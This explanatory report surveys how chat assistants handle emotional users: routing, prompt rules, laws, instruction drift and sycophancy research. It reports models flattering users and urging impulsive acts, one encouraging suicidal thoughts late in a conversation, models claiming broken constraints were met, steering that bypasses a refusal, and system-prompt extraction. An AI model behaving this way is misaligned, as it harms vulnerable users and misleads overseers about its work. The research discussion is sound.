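The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Liu and colleagues changed whether help appeared and measured what people then got right. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues changed how a reply was written and had raters judge it on behalf of an imagined user, which makes an effect harder to find. The shop might gain more from using anger to decide when to offer help from a member of staff than from finely adjusting its tone. An unneeded offer also does little harm. In Liu and colleagues'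 study, the software's estimate matched people's own reports of needing help only 61% of the time, but anyone who didn't want the help could decline it.

### ChatGPT's safety router

ChatGPT has the best-known router for emotional messages. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. This would happen whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests.

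Later that month the company began testing the system. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the trigger more broadly as "sensitive and emotional topics". He added that the router works message by message, the switch is temporary, and ChatGPT names the active model when asked.

Users objected quickly. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that many paying customers were angry that ChatGPT switched them from the model they had picked whenever a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive. According to The Decoder, critics found the system patronising and complained that it didn't tell users when it switched models. One user examined ChatGPT's technical data and found replies from a model named "gpt-5-chat-safety". The resulting report, lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in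 OpenAI's GPT Models*, concludes that the router responded to any message implying a personal or emotional relationship with the model, not just to messages showing acute distress.

One user's chosen test messages can't show how often harmless messages triggered the switch, but Turley's own wording is broad enough to cover them.

Switching one message at a time should limit the harm of a false alarm to one reply. But in the forum post *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber complained that long conversations stayed on the restricted model regardless of the model selected or the topic. The subscriber suspected a bug, though one complaint is weak evidence. It could also happen without a bug, because OpenAI's router considers the conversation's context, so an upsetting message from an hour ago could keep triggering a switch that is meant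 to be temporary.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 and found that it now handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did. OpenAI then routed sensitive messages from users of non-reasoning models to the faster GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning model. This changed little for people already using GPT-5 Instant but a lot for those who had chosen the older GPT-4o, to which some users had become attached.

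That switch probably helped people in real danger. OpenAI reported later that month that clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. Someone who was merely sentimental about a pet had much less to gain from the switch but still had the irritation of a new voice.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Free and Go users to reasoning models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Storyboard18 described this as the loss of a safeguard for emotional conversations and reported OpenAI's response that GPT-5.2 Instant had improved enough to handle them. Sensitive messages had already been going to a fast model since October, so the loss was smaller than Storyboard18's description suggests. In February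 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many complaints, from ChatGPT.

Since then, OpenAI has put more emphasis on training the default model. In May 2026 it described teaching ChatGPT to calm a conversation down, refuse harmful details or suggest safer alternatives when it recognises danger. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 introduce GPT-6 Sol for paid plans and GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go, but do not mention safety routing. It is unclear whether a router still redirects emotional messages.

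### A state machine with a model inside it

Sharma, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection*, combined code and a language model in a chat system for nine middle-school children at a robot-building camp. The code moves through a fixed series of topics, including the child's goals, plans, current work and feelings about an upcoming show. Some questions have buttons, and pressing one moves the conversation on. Others allow free text, which goes through two steps:

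1. The model answers YES or NO to whether the reply is relevant and detailed enough.
2. After a YES, the code moves to the next topic. After a NO, the model writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far.

One child had wished for a robot that could walk and talk. When asked how the robot would come about, the child replied "by coding". The model classified this answer as too vague and generated a request for more detail that referred to the earlier wish. Children gave fuller answers when such questions fitted what they had been talking about. But the system also repeated itself and got the context or the child's feelings wrong, which reduced their engagement. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether combining a script with a model works better than using either alone.

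A machine that advances only after a satisfactory answer repeats its questions most to the people least willing to answer them. At the shop, it would ask the furious customer for her order number a third time. The design can avoid this by treating anger as an event that ends the questioning, so that she goes straight to a member of staff after one angry reply or two failed attempts.

Training is another option. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick a strategy first and then the wording, with separate feedback on each. The 14-billion-parameter model performed about as well as planning methods built on GPT-5.5, though only with simulated users. They used the same method for emotional support, persuading people to donate and bargaining over a price. It improves whichever outcome the trainer rewards,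 so a shop that rewarded low refund costs could end up with an assistant that is good at wearing angry customers down. The list of settings that anger may not change therefore matters just as much for a trained policy.

### Claude's rules as state machines

Some of the rules in Claude's prompts also describe state machines, but Claude has to run them using only the transcript. For example, it has to notice there that it refused earlier, whereas code could store "refused" in a variable.

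The Fable 5.1 prompt, as Willison quotes it, forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, with an exception for songs and poems first published before 1929. After one refusal, Claude "keeps declining narrower or reworded versions" until the conversation ends. This makes it a *persistent rule*, a state-dependent rule that, once triggered, stays in force for the rest of the conversation. It has two states:

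| Current state | What the user does | Next state | Claude's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Asks for anything else | Open | Helps as usual |
| Open | Asks for protected lyrics | Declined | Declines, offers to describe the song |
| Declined | Asks again in other words | Declined | Declines again |
| Declined | Asks for something unrelated | Declined | Helps as usual |

No row leads from "declined" back to "open", because users can reword a request and try again. If Claude judged each rewording afresh, with an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving in, a user who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

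A rule triggered by mistake stays in effect as long as one triggered correctly. Suppose a songwriter pastes in her own chorus and asks Claude to repeat it with one line changed, and Claude declines because it takes the chorus for a published song. Telling Claude that she wrote it may not help, because the rule specifically covers pasted lines that a person describes as their own. After the refusal, her explanation can look like another rewording of the request. The transcript accurately records that Claude refused, but the rule has no step for reconsidering whether Claude should have, so her simplest option is to start a new conversation.

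The rule on abuse changed in the opposite direction. Fable 5's prompt described three states, which amount to normal, warned and ended. Claude was to stay polite towards an abusive user and give one warning, after which it could close the conversation. Fable 5.1's published prompt includes neither the warning nor the option to close the conversation. Under that prompt, Claude needn't apologise when someone is unnecessarily rude and shouldn't become "increasingly submissive" when abused. It should acknowledge what went wrong, keep working on the problem and maintain its self-respect.

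The difference matters when the model misreads someone. Suppose the kettle customer swears about the courier and the model thinks she is insulting it. Under the old wording, she could receive an undeserved warning, and her next outburst could end the chat before her question was answered. Under the new wording, she would miss an apology or two, but the assistant would keep looking into the order. The new text sets no limit on prolonged abuse, but unpublished instructions for the tool that ends conversations probably still do.

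How a persistent rule should be lifted depends on whether the user has a reason to evade it. A user who wants copyrighted lyrics has one, and a user whom the rule on disordered eating protects may have one too. If a simple denial switched off either rule, the rule would fail in the cases it was written for. The deployer can instead require a different kind of evidence, such as a human review, or let the rule expire after a set time. A rule that only adjusts tone doesn't need this protection against evasion. The shop can re-estimate the customer's anger with each message, and if she has calmed down by her third message, the assistant can return to its usual manner.

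### Rules that the law requires

Some products are legally required to adapt their replies to a user's state. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers *companion chatbots*, AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Bots that a business uses only for customer service are exempt, so the law doesn't cover the shop's assistant. It is less clear whether the law covers a general assistant that people also use for company.

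The main duties of an operator depend on different states:

| State | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| A reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human | Give clear notice that it is AI |
| The user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service, as part of a published protocol |
| The operator knows that the user is a minor | Disclose that the chatbot is AI and take measures against sexually explicit content |
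| A known minor continues a conversation | Give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and that the chatbot isn't human |

The three-hour reminder needs only a clock and the user's age, so code can handle it reliably. The crisis referral depends on recognising what the user means, so it has all the difficulties of detection. The law sets no minimum accuracy for this recognition, but from July 2027 it requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A rule in the prompt doesn't produce that count by itself, so an operator that relies on one also needs a way to log referrals. The count will be hard to interpret, because careful detection and frequent false alarms both raise it.

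An operator that fails to recognise a person in danger also faces legal risk. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Its timed reminders go further than California's because they don't depend on knowing who is a child. Users of every age must be told that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation.

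## Why instructions weaken in long conversations

A persistent rule protects a user only if the model still follows it a hundred messages later. *Drift* is an assistant's gradual departure from its instructions as a conversation gets longer.

The early evidence came from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt. One prompt might require French and the other a joyful tone. To measure drift at a given round, the researchers went back to that point in the transcript, replaced the other copy's message with a test question, and had the tested copy answer it. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, for example by the probability that it was in French. The test questions never entered the conversation, so they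 couldn't act as reminders.

Across 200 conversations between two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B, each copy followed its own prompt less and less over the eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never seen, apparently by picking it up from the replies. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its prompt. Both models are now obsolete, but later studies still use the same method of testing a branch of the conversation.

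### What newer models do

Most 2026 models hold a simple rule for much longer. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A simulated user set a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, then asked questions that invited longer answers. On average, the models kept the rule and completed the request 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. DeepSeek V4 Flash never failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64% to 54% and accounted for 47 of the 79 failures.

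The six models other than Gemini scored 94.4% on rules about numbers, format and logic at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. Each figure is based on 72 replies, so the drop between turns 30 and 50 is a difference of four replies.

*SEQUOR* (2026) found a steadier decline. Even with a single constraint, accuracy fell by up to 12% over 50 turns in three of its test conditions. When the test replaced old constraints with new ones, accuracy returned to its first-turn level. Since the transcript was no shorter at that point, this suggests that an instruction's age matters more than the transcript's length.

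Smaller models seem to degrade more in long conversations. *PASK* (2026) tested proactive assistants over up to 60 turns, and GPT-5 Mini's score fell from 86.7 to 70.3. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 85.6 to 89.2 within the first dozen turns, perhaps because the extra context helped. These scores measure task performance, though, and a model can get better at a task while following its instructions less closely.

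An instruction about manner can fade much faster than one about format. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026), four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. Every four messages, a panel of models rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages. A shop's instruction to be calm and plain is easier to keep up than a set of symptoms, but it also concerns manner, so a test with bullet points would be poor evidence of how well a model keeps following it.

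### Steady decay or a stable level

It matters to a deployer whether drift keeps growing or levels off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off. They measure how far a model's predictions differ from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, that has read the same conversation and the original goal. At turn *t*, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

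*D*ₜ = Σ *q*ₜ(*y*) × ln(*q*ₜ(*y*) / *p*ₜ(*y*))

Here *q*ₜ(*y*) is the probability the tested model gives to a continuation *y*, and *p*ₜ(*y*) is the reference model's probability. If the two models assign the same probabilities, *D* is 0. If only two continuations are possible, and the reference model gives them 90% and 10% while the tested model gives each 50%, *D* is about 0.51. The measure detects changes that a pass-or-fail check would miss, but it also counts harmless differences in style between the two models, so only its change over time can indicate drift.

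The researchers tested three models, the largest of them Llama-3.1-70B, in short conversations. In one task the model had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal tone while the user asked for anecdotes and a more conversational style. In another it played a customer with a fixed goal. Divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing. They then fitted a line to its change from one turn to the next:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *D*ₜ + noise

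The change averages zero at *D*\* = −*a*/*b*, which they call the equilibrium. For Llama-3.1-8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so the equilibrium was 20.4. They take the negative *b* as evidence of a restoring force that pulls the model back after it strays.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. If divergence varied at random around a fixed average, a lower value would tend to follow an unusually high one, and *b* would be near −1 even without a restoring force. For Llama-3.1-70B, *b* was −1.05. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, it was −2.44. Taken literally, each deviation would lead to one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so divergence wouldn't settle at a stable level. The data do show that divergence had no upward trend in these conversations, which is useful to know even without the theory.

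Other studies find both patterns. The simulated student's symptoms were still declining at message 28. Leins and colleagues suggest that in a task-based conversation the other party keeps mentioning the goal, whereas the student's friend never restated the persona. If they are right, an assistant should follow its instructions more steadily in a chat about a missing parcel than in a long companionship chat, where nothing the user writes brings them up again. Behaviour can also level off at a mediocre standard. The models playing customers were stable but scored only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 for staying on goal.

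### Models that restate the rules they break

The natural explanation for drift is that the model has lost track of the instruction. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, a study from April 2026, tested this directly. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as limits on resources. There were four conditions:

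- a single request for the proposal
- six turns in which the user writes only "Continue."
- six turns of pressure, with requests to make the proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add a component
- the same pressure, with pauses after turns 2 and 4 for the model to go back over the brief

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof branched the conversation and asked the model to restate its constraints. After Kruthof reran some answers that a length limit had cut off, every model passed this check in every pressure run. The table gives the share of pressure runs in which the model restated the constraints correctly but its final proposal didn't fully satisfy them.

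| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

These rates overstate the harm. A run counts even if the proposal only stretches one constraint, and 91% of the counted runs were of that kind under the Opus judge. Some failures also came before any pressure. Flash-Lite already fell short in 42.1% of runs at turn 1, rising to 78.9% at turn 2 and 86.8% at turn 5. Human raters, whose results are easier to interpret, found an outright violation in 7.7% of the single-request proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

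The brief stayed in the context throughout, and the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the window, so the models could always refer to it. They could copy the constraints when asked and still write a proposal that broke them. Zhu and Yuan found the same in 70 of the 79 failures they recorded. At turn 50, all five failures on numerical rules in their study involved counting something within the reply, which suggests that the models had the rule but applied it badly.

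A deployer therefore learns little by asking an assistant what its rules are, and asking it to check its own work may not help much either. In part of Kruthof's data, the models' closing checklists included 229 constraints that their proposals had broken. The models marked 223 of these as met and flagged none as broken.

### Which causes have been tested

User pressure has the clearest causal evidence. Kruthof's pressure and "Continue." conditions used the same briefs, models and number of turns, but adherence was about a third of a point lower under pressure on a 0–4 scale. Some of this drop may be reasonable obedience, since a user who asks for one more component could be relaxing a limit she set herself, though she can't relax one the deployer set.

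Evidence partly supports the explanation that instructions weaken because attention to the system prompt falls. In one attention head of a small LLaMA model, Li and colleagues found that the share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly level within each reply and dropped sharply between turns. This shows only that attention and obedience fall together. They then used a method called split-softmax to raise the system prompt's share from *π* to *π*ᵏ, where *k* is between 0 and 1. With *k* at 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. The model followed its prompt better, so attention does affect obedience, though extra attention could help even if something else had weakened the instructions.

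*IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured each role's influence by removing all of its text and recording how much the model's prediction for the first token of its reply changed. In single exchanges, when a model trained to respect the hierarchy followed the system prompt, that prompt usually had more influence than the user's text. In longer conversations, the system prompt no longer had more influence on average, even when the model followed it. The deletions show that the user's text has an effect, but because longer conversations contain more of that text, they don't show how much of the effect comes from the user's requests and how much from the amount of text.

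Another proposed cause is that models imitate their own earlier replies. Imitation may entrench a departure from instructions once it has happened, which fits Liu, Jang and colleagues' association of the worst failures with a history that reinforces the user's preferred format. But it doesn't explain how the departure begins, because imitation should preserve good behaviour as well as bad. The simulated student's first replies were full of symptoms, yet the later ones lost them.

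Models may also build on early mistakes. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that performance drops by 39% on average when a task's instructions arrive over several turns. The finding doesn't establish that uncorrected mistakes cause the drop. Researchers could test this by correcting the first mistaken reply in a transcript and rerunning the rest, but none of the drift studies here did so.

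### Long conversations with distressed users

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline at first but, after many messages, "eventually offer an answer that goes against our safeguards".

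The company gave no figures. It attributed the problem to parts of the model's safety training degrading as the conversation grows. That description is loose, because the model's weights stay the same throughout. The text the model reads does change, and this can evidently weaken trained behaviour as well as written rules.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. It compares a model's average activations when it replies as an ordinary assistant with its average when it plays other roles. The difference is a direction, and a reply's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts that Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant end during a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

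The researchers replayed conversations like this one with the same user messages while keeping the activations within a normal range, a method called activation capping. The harmful behaviour diminished even though the user's words were identical, which is causal evidence that the shift in activations contributes to the harm. But the conversations were selected case studies, so they don't establish how often such a shift occurs.

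Zhu and Yuan also report that 71% of failures to keep an assigned persona followed emotionally charged messages. That figure rests on very few failures, either 8 or 18 in all, depending on which of their two conflicting sets of averages is used.

### Reminders

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction. Zhu and Yuan found that putting the active rule in front of the conversation again recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens. Results vary widely between models. In Kruthof's study, going back over the brief reduced failures from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. In simulated customer conversations, Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 4 and 7, and divergence fell by 6% to 12% on average. In their rewriting task, however, the estimated equilibrium divergence for Llama-3.1-70B rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

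Leins and colleagues compared five kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations. Four of them either repeated the full persona or told the model in two sentences to remember it, and came either on a fixed schedule or whenever the ratings had moved far enough from their starting point. For the fifth, a separate model compared the recent ratings with the original ones and wrote a short instruction about the behaviours that had changed.

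| Reminder | Timing | Cut in the rate of decline | Final symptom score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two-sentence reminder | When drift is detected | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full persona | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full persona | When drift is detected | 38% | 12.9 |
| Specific correction | When drift is detected | 87% | 18.9 |

Detecting drift was much more useful for deciding what to correct than for deciding only when to correct it, which brought no clear benefit. For the shop, this suggests adding "the last two replies were curt, so acknowledge the delay before asking for anything" rather than repeating the tone policy. The 87% probably overstates how well the method works, because the correcting model used the same 18 symptom ratings that the researchers used to score the result.

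None of these reminders stopped the decline, and their effect wore off quickly. Under the fixed schedule, the average score hardly changed across intervals with a reminder (−0.6 points for the short reminder and +0.8 for the full persona) but fell by about 5 points across intervals without one. A customer could notice the assistant's manner slip and then abruptly recover. The study didn't test whether the conversations felt natural, so it's unclear how much users would mind.

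Reminders can also make models follow rules that no longer apply. When a simulated user changed a rule but the reminder still contained the old version, the models followed the old one in 74.3% of Zhu and Yuan's tests. Updating the reminder reduced this to zero. Similarly, a reminder that a customer is furious would mislead the model once she has calmed down.

Repeating a long prompt also uses many tokens. If an application repeated a 4,200-token system prompt every ten messages and kept each copy, the copies would take up 84,000 tokens by message 200. Leins and colleagues avoided this build-up by removing each reminder after one reply.

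### Starting again

A new session puts the instructions back at the start of a short text. The recovery in *SEQUOR* after a change of constraints suggests that much of the benefit comes from fresh instructions, and *FronTalk* (2026), a web programming test, suggests that a shorter history alone helps less. Limiting the context to 10,000 tokens instead of 30,000 raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 42.0 to 47.8, but the same model scored 76.1 in the single-turn version. Starting a new session with all the requirements in one message therefore looks more promising than deleting old messages.

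Trimming can also delete the instructions. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a memory system that retrieves relevant parts of the history and stores lasting instructions separately. Without the separate store, its score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95.

An upset customer might have to explain everything yet again in a new session. Starting one also ends any persistent rule triggered in the old session, including one that protects the user, unless something like OpenAI's safety summaries carries over the reason for the rule.

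### Steering the model from inside

A deployer with access to the weights can strengthen an instruction without repeating it. *DIAL* (2026) trains a small add-on that adjusts the model's activations at every token. The training target combines the model's predictions with and without the instruction:

*p*(next token) ∝ *p*(without)¹⁻ᵅ × *p*(with)ᵅ

At α = 1 this is the same as ordinary prompting, and higher values exaggerate the instruction's effect. In ten-turn conversations, judges scored from 0 to 2 how clearly each reply expressed a required concept, such as Shakespeare. With an instruction given once, the score fell from 1.44 at turn 1 to 0.64 at turn 2 and 0.20 at turn 10. With DIAL at α = 2, the scores at those turns were 1.55, 1.13 and 0.69. The test put the instruction in the first user message, so the model may have taken it to cover only the first request, which would explain much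 of the sudden drop.

Restating the instruction in every turn worked better than DIAL alone, scoring 1.27 at turn 10, and combining the two scored 1.62. DIAL's effect also faded less when its training included earlier, unrelated turns. That version's overall score, which also covers fluency and answering the request, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, while the original's was 0.75 at turn 10.

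The evidence comes from small models, and stronger steering can reduce coherence. Steering can also bypass a refusal. When prompted to adopt an evil persona, Microsoft's Phi-4 refused and scored 0 out of 100 for expressing it. It scored 24.4 with DIAL at α = 2 and no such prompt. A filter that inspects only the prompt would find nothing wrong, so a company that uses such a method has to control who can set the instruction and its strength, and check the replies.

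## Flattery, warmth and excessive caution with emotional users

An assistant can follow its instructions throughout a long conversation and still treat an upset person badly. Suppose a woman writes at midnight that her boyfriend of four years has left her for a colleague. She is furious and about to send his private messages to everyone at his office, and she wants the assistant to tell her that he deserves it.

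| Reply | What the assistant might write | Effect on her |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "He deserves everything he gets, and you're so strong for standing up for yourself. Here's an email to his whole office." | Helps her do something tonight that she can't undo |
| Alarmed | "It sounds like you're in crisis. Stop and take a breath. I can't help with this, but a trained counsellor can." | Treats anger as an illness and leaves her alone with it |
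| Good | "Four years, and he left you for someone he works with. Of course you're furious. I wouldn't send those messages tonight, because you can't take them back. Do you want to write what you'd say to him and look at it tomorrow?" | Takes her anger seriously, disagrees with the plan and leaves the decision to her |

The flattering reply is *sycophancy*, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. The alarmed reply would be closer to right if she had written that she wanted to hurt him or herself, but she hadn't. Assistants can make the same two errors with elated users. If a man decides overnight to put his savings into a friend's bar, the assistant may call him a visionary or ask whether he is having a manic episode.

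### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of flattery is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model praised people and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which is how it would have responded to the woman in the example.

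The cause lay mostly in training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning scores each reply with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

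A small invented example shows how this can happen without anybody rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose training scores each reply as

score = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × user rating

An honest reply to the woman gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 from users, who don't like it, while a flattering reply gets 0.5 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58, when the weight on user feedback, *w*, is 0.2, but the flattering one scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, when *w* is 0.5. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

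The company's tests missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its standard test sets, including those on behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and someone who wants agreement isn't malicious.
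- Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery.

The user trial was a particularly weak check because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal the update had just trained the model to optimize. OpenAI gave the metrics more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

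By Sunday 27 April the behaviour was obvious. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says quickly mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't explain why the prompt change wasn't enough, but the likely reason is that the new habits were in the weights. A prompt can counteract those habits but not remove them, and it is as unreliable as any other written instruction.

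The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a well-known hacker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery. This is compatible with OpenAI's account of the reward signals, since the prompt and the reward signals could both have encouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune that the company's Model Spec had a section against sycophancy. That written rule had not ensured adequate training or testing against sycophancy.

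OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking its launch, even when user trials look good.

### Training a model to be warmer

OpenAI changed many things at once, so the episode can't show whether a friendlier manner alone makes a model less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

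Researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation, without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

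The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher on every task, by between 4.9 percentage points (general knowledge) and 8.6 (medicine). The abstract's figure of "10 to 30" points is well above these averages, which are for plain questions. The researchers also added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, relationship to the model or stakes. Some versions also included a false belief.

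| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness, averaged) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness accounted for most of the emotional effect. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, so this evidence suggests the woman with the screenshots is more likely to get a false answer the next morning, when she is miserable, than while she is furious. In one example, a sad user says he thinks the Earth is flat and asks if it is. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

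General damage from fine-tuning doesn't easily explain the result. The warm models kept their scores on school mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often as before. Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had an effect similar to that of the warm training, but smaller and less consistent.

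This is odd because the warm examples were supposed to be accurate. If the rewriting worked as intended (the researchers checked 50 random replies), the models learned a tone from true statements and then used it in false ones. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who are being warm often avoid contradicting each other, so the two habits appear together in the models' training text. The definition of warmth may also have contributed, because it included validation, and validating a feeling can easily lead to validating a belief.

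Ibrahim and colleagues caution that their findings may not generalise, because messages that combine a personal disclosure with a factual question may be rare in practice and commercial developers use more elaborate training. All five models date from 2024.

### The dispute over the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the fine-tuning data caused the declines, not the warmth. They trained two versions of each of three models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, one with the original replies and one with warm replies. The original replies often did as much harm as the warm ones, or more. DeepSeek-R1's score on school mathematics fell from 0.82 to 0.55 with the original replies and to 0.59 with the warm ones. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.39 to 0.25 with the original replies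 but rose slightly, to 0.41, with the warm ones.

This shows that fine-tuning can make a model less reliable without any change of tone. It is weaker evidence against Ibrahim and colleagues, whose warm models kept their mathematical ability. When neutral training already does so much general damage, any further effect of warmth is hard to detect. The cold-style control also counts against the objection, because it used the same conversations and left accuracy mostly intact.

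Shi and colleagues' other experiment fits the original finding better than their title does. They built a smaller training set matched to the tests and had GPT-4o answer the same prompts twice, once warmly throughout and once in a tone suited to the subject. The suited tone was direct for mathematics and law, firm where a user pressed for agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The table gives scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise expresses; higher scores mean greater honesty.

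| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, and the matched tone did better each time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone, since GPT-4o wrote new answers for each version and its warm answers may have been less honest to begin with. This set also had no neutral version.

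Prompting for warmth gave mixed results. A prompt asking for warmth everywhere lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on general knowledge from 0.732 to 0.620, while one that asked for warmth only with emotional content gave the best score of all. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same warm-everywhere prompt raised the mathematics score from 0.390 to 0.646 but halved the medical reasoning score, from 0.434 to 0.217. A deployer therefore can't assume that a friendly line in the prompt is either harmless or harmful. Both groups' results support asking for warmth where the user has brought up a feeling and leaving factual answers, such as a drug dose, unchanged.

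### Emotion concepts inside a model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the link between warmth and agreement. They had the model write short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, such as "loving", "calm" or "desperate". They recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories and averaged them for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions to get one vector per emotion, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text.

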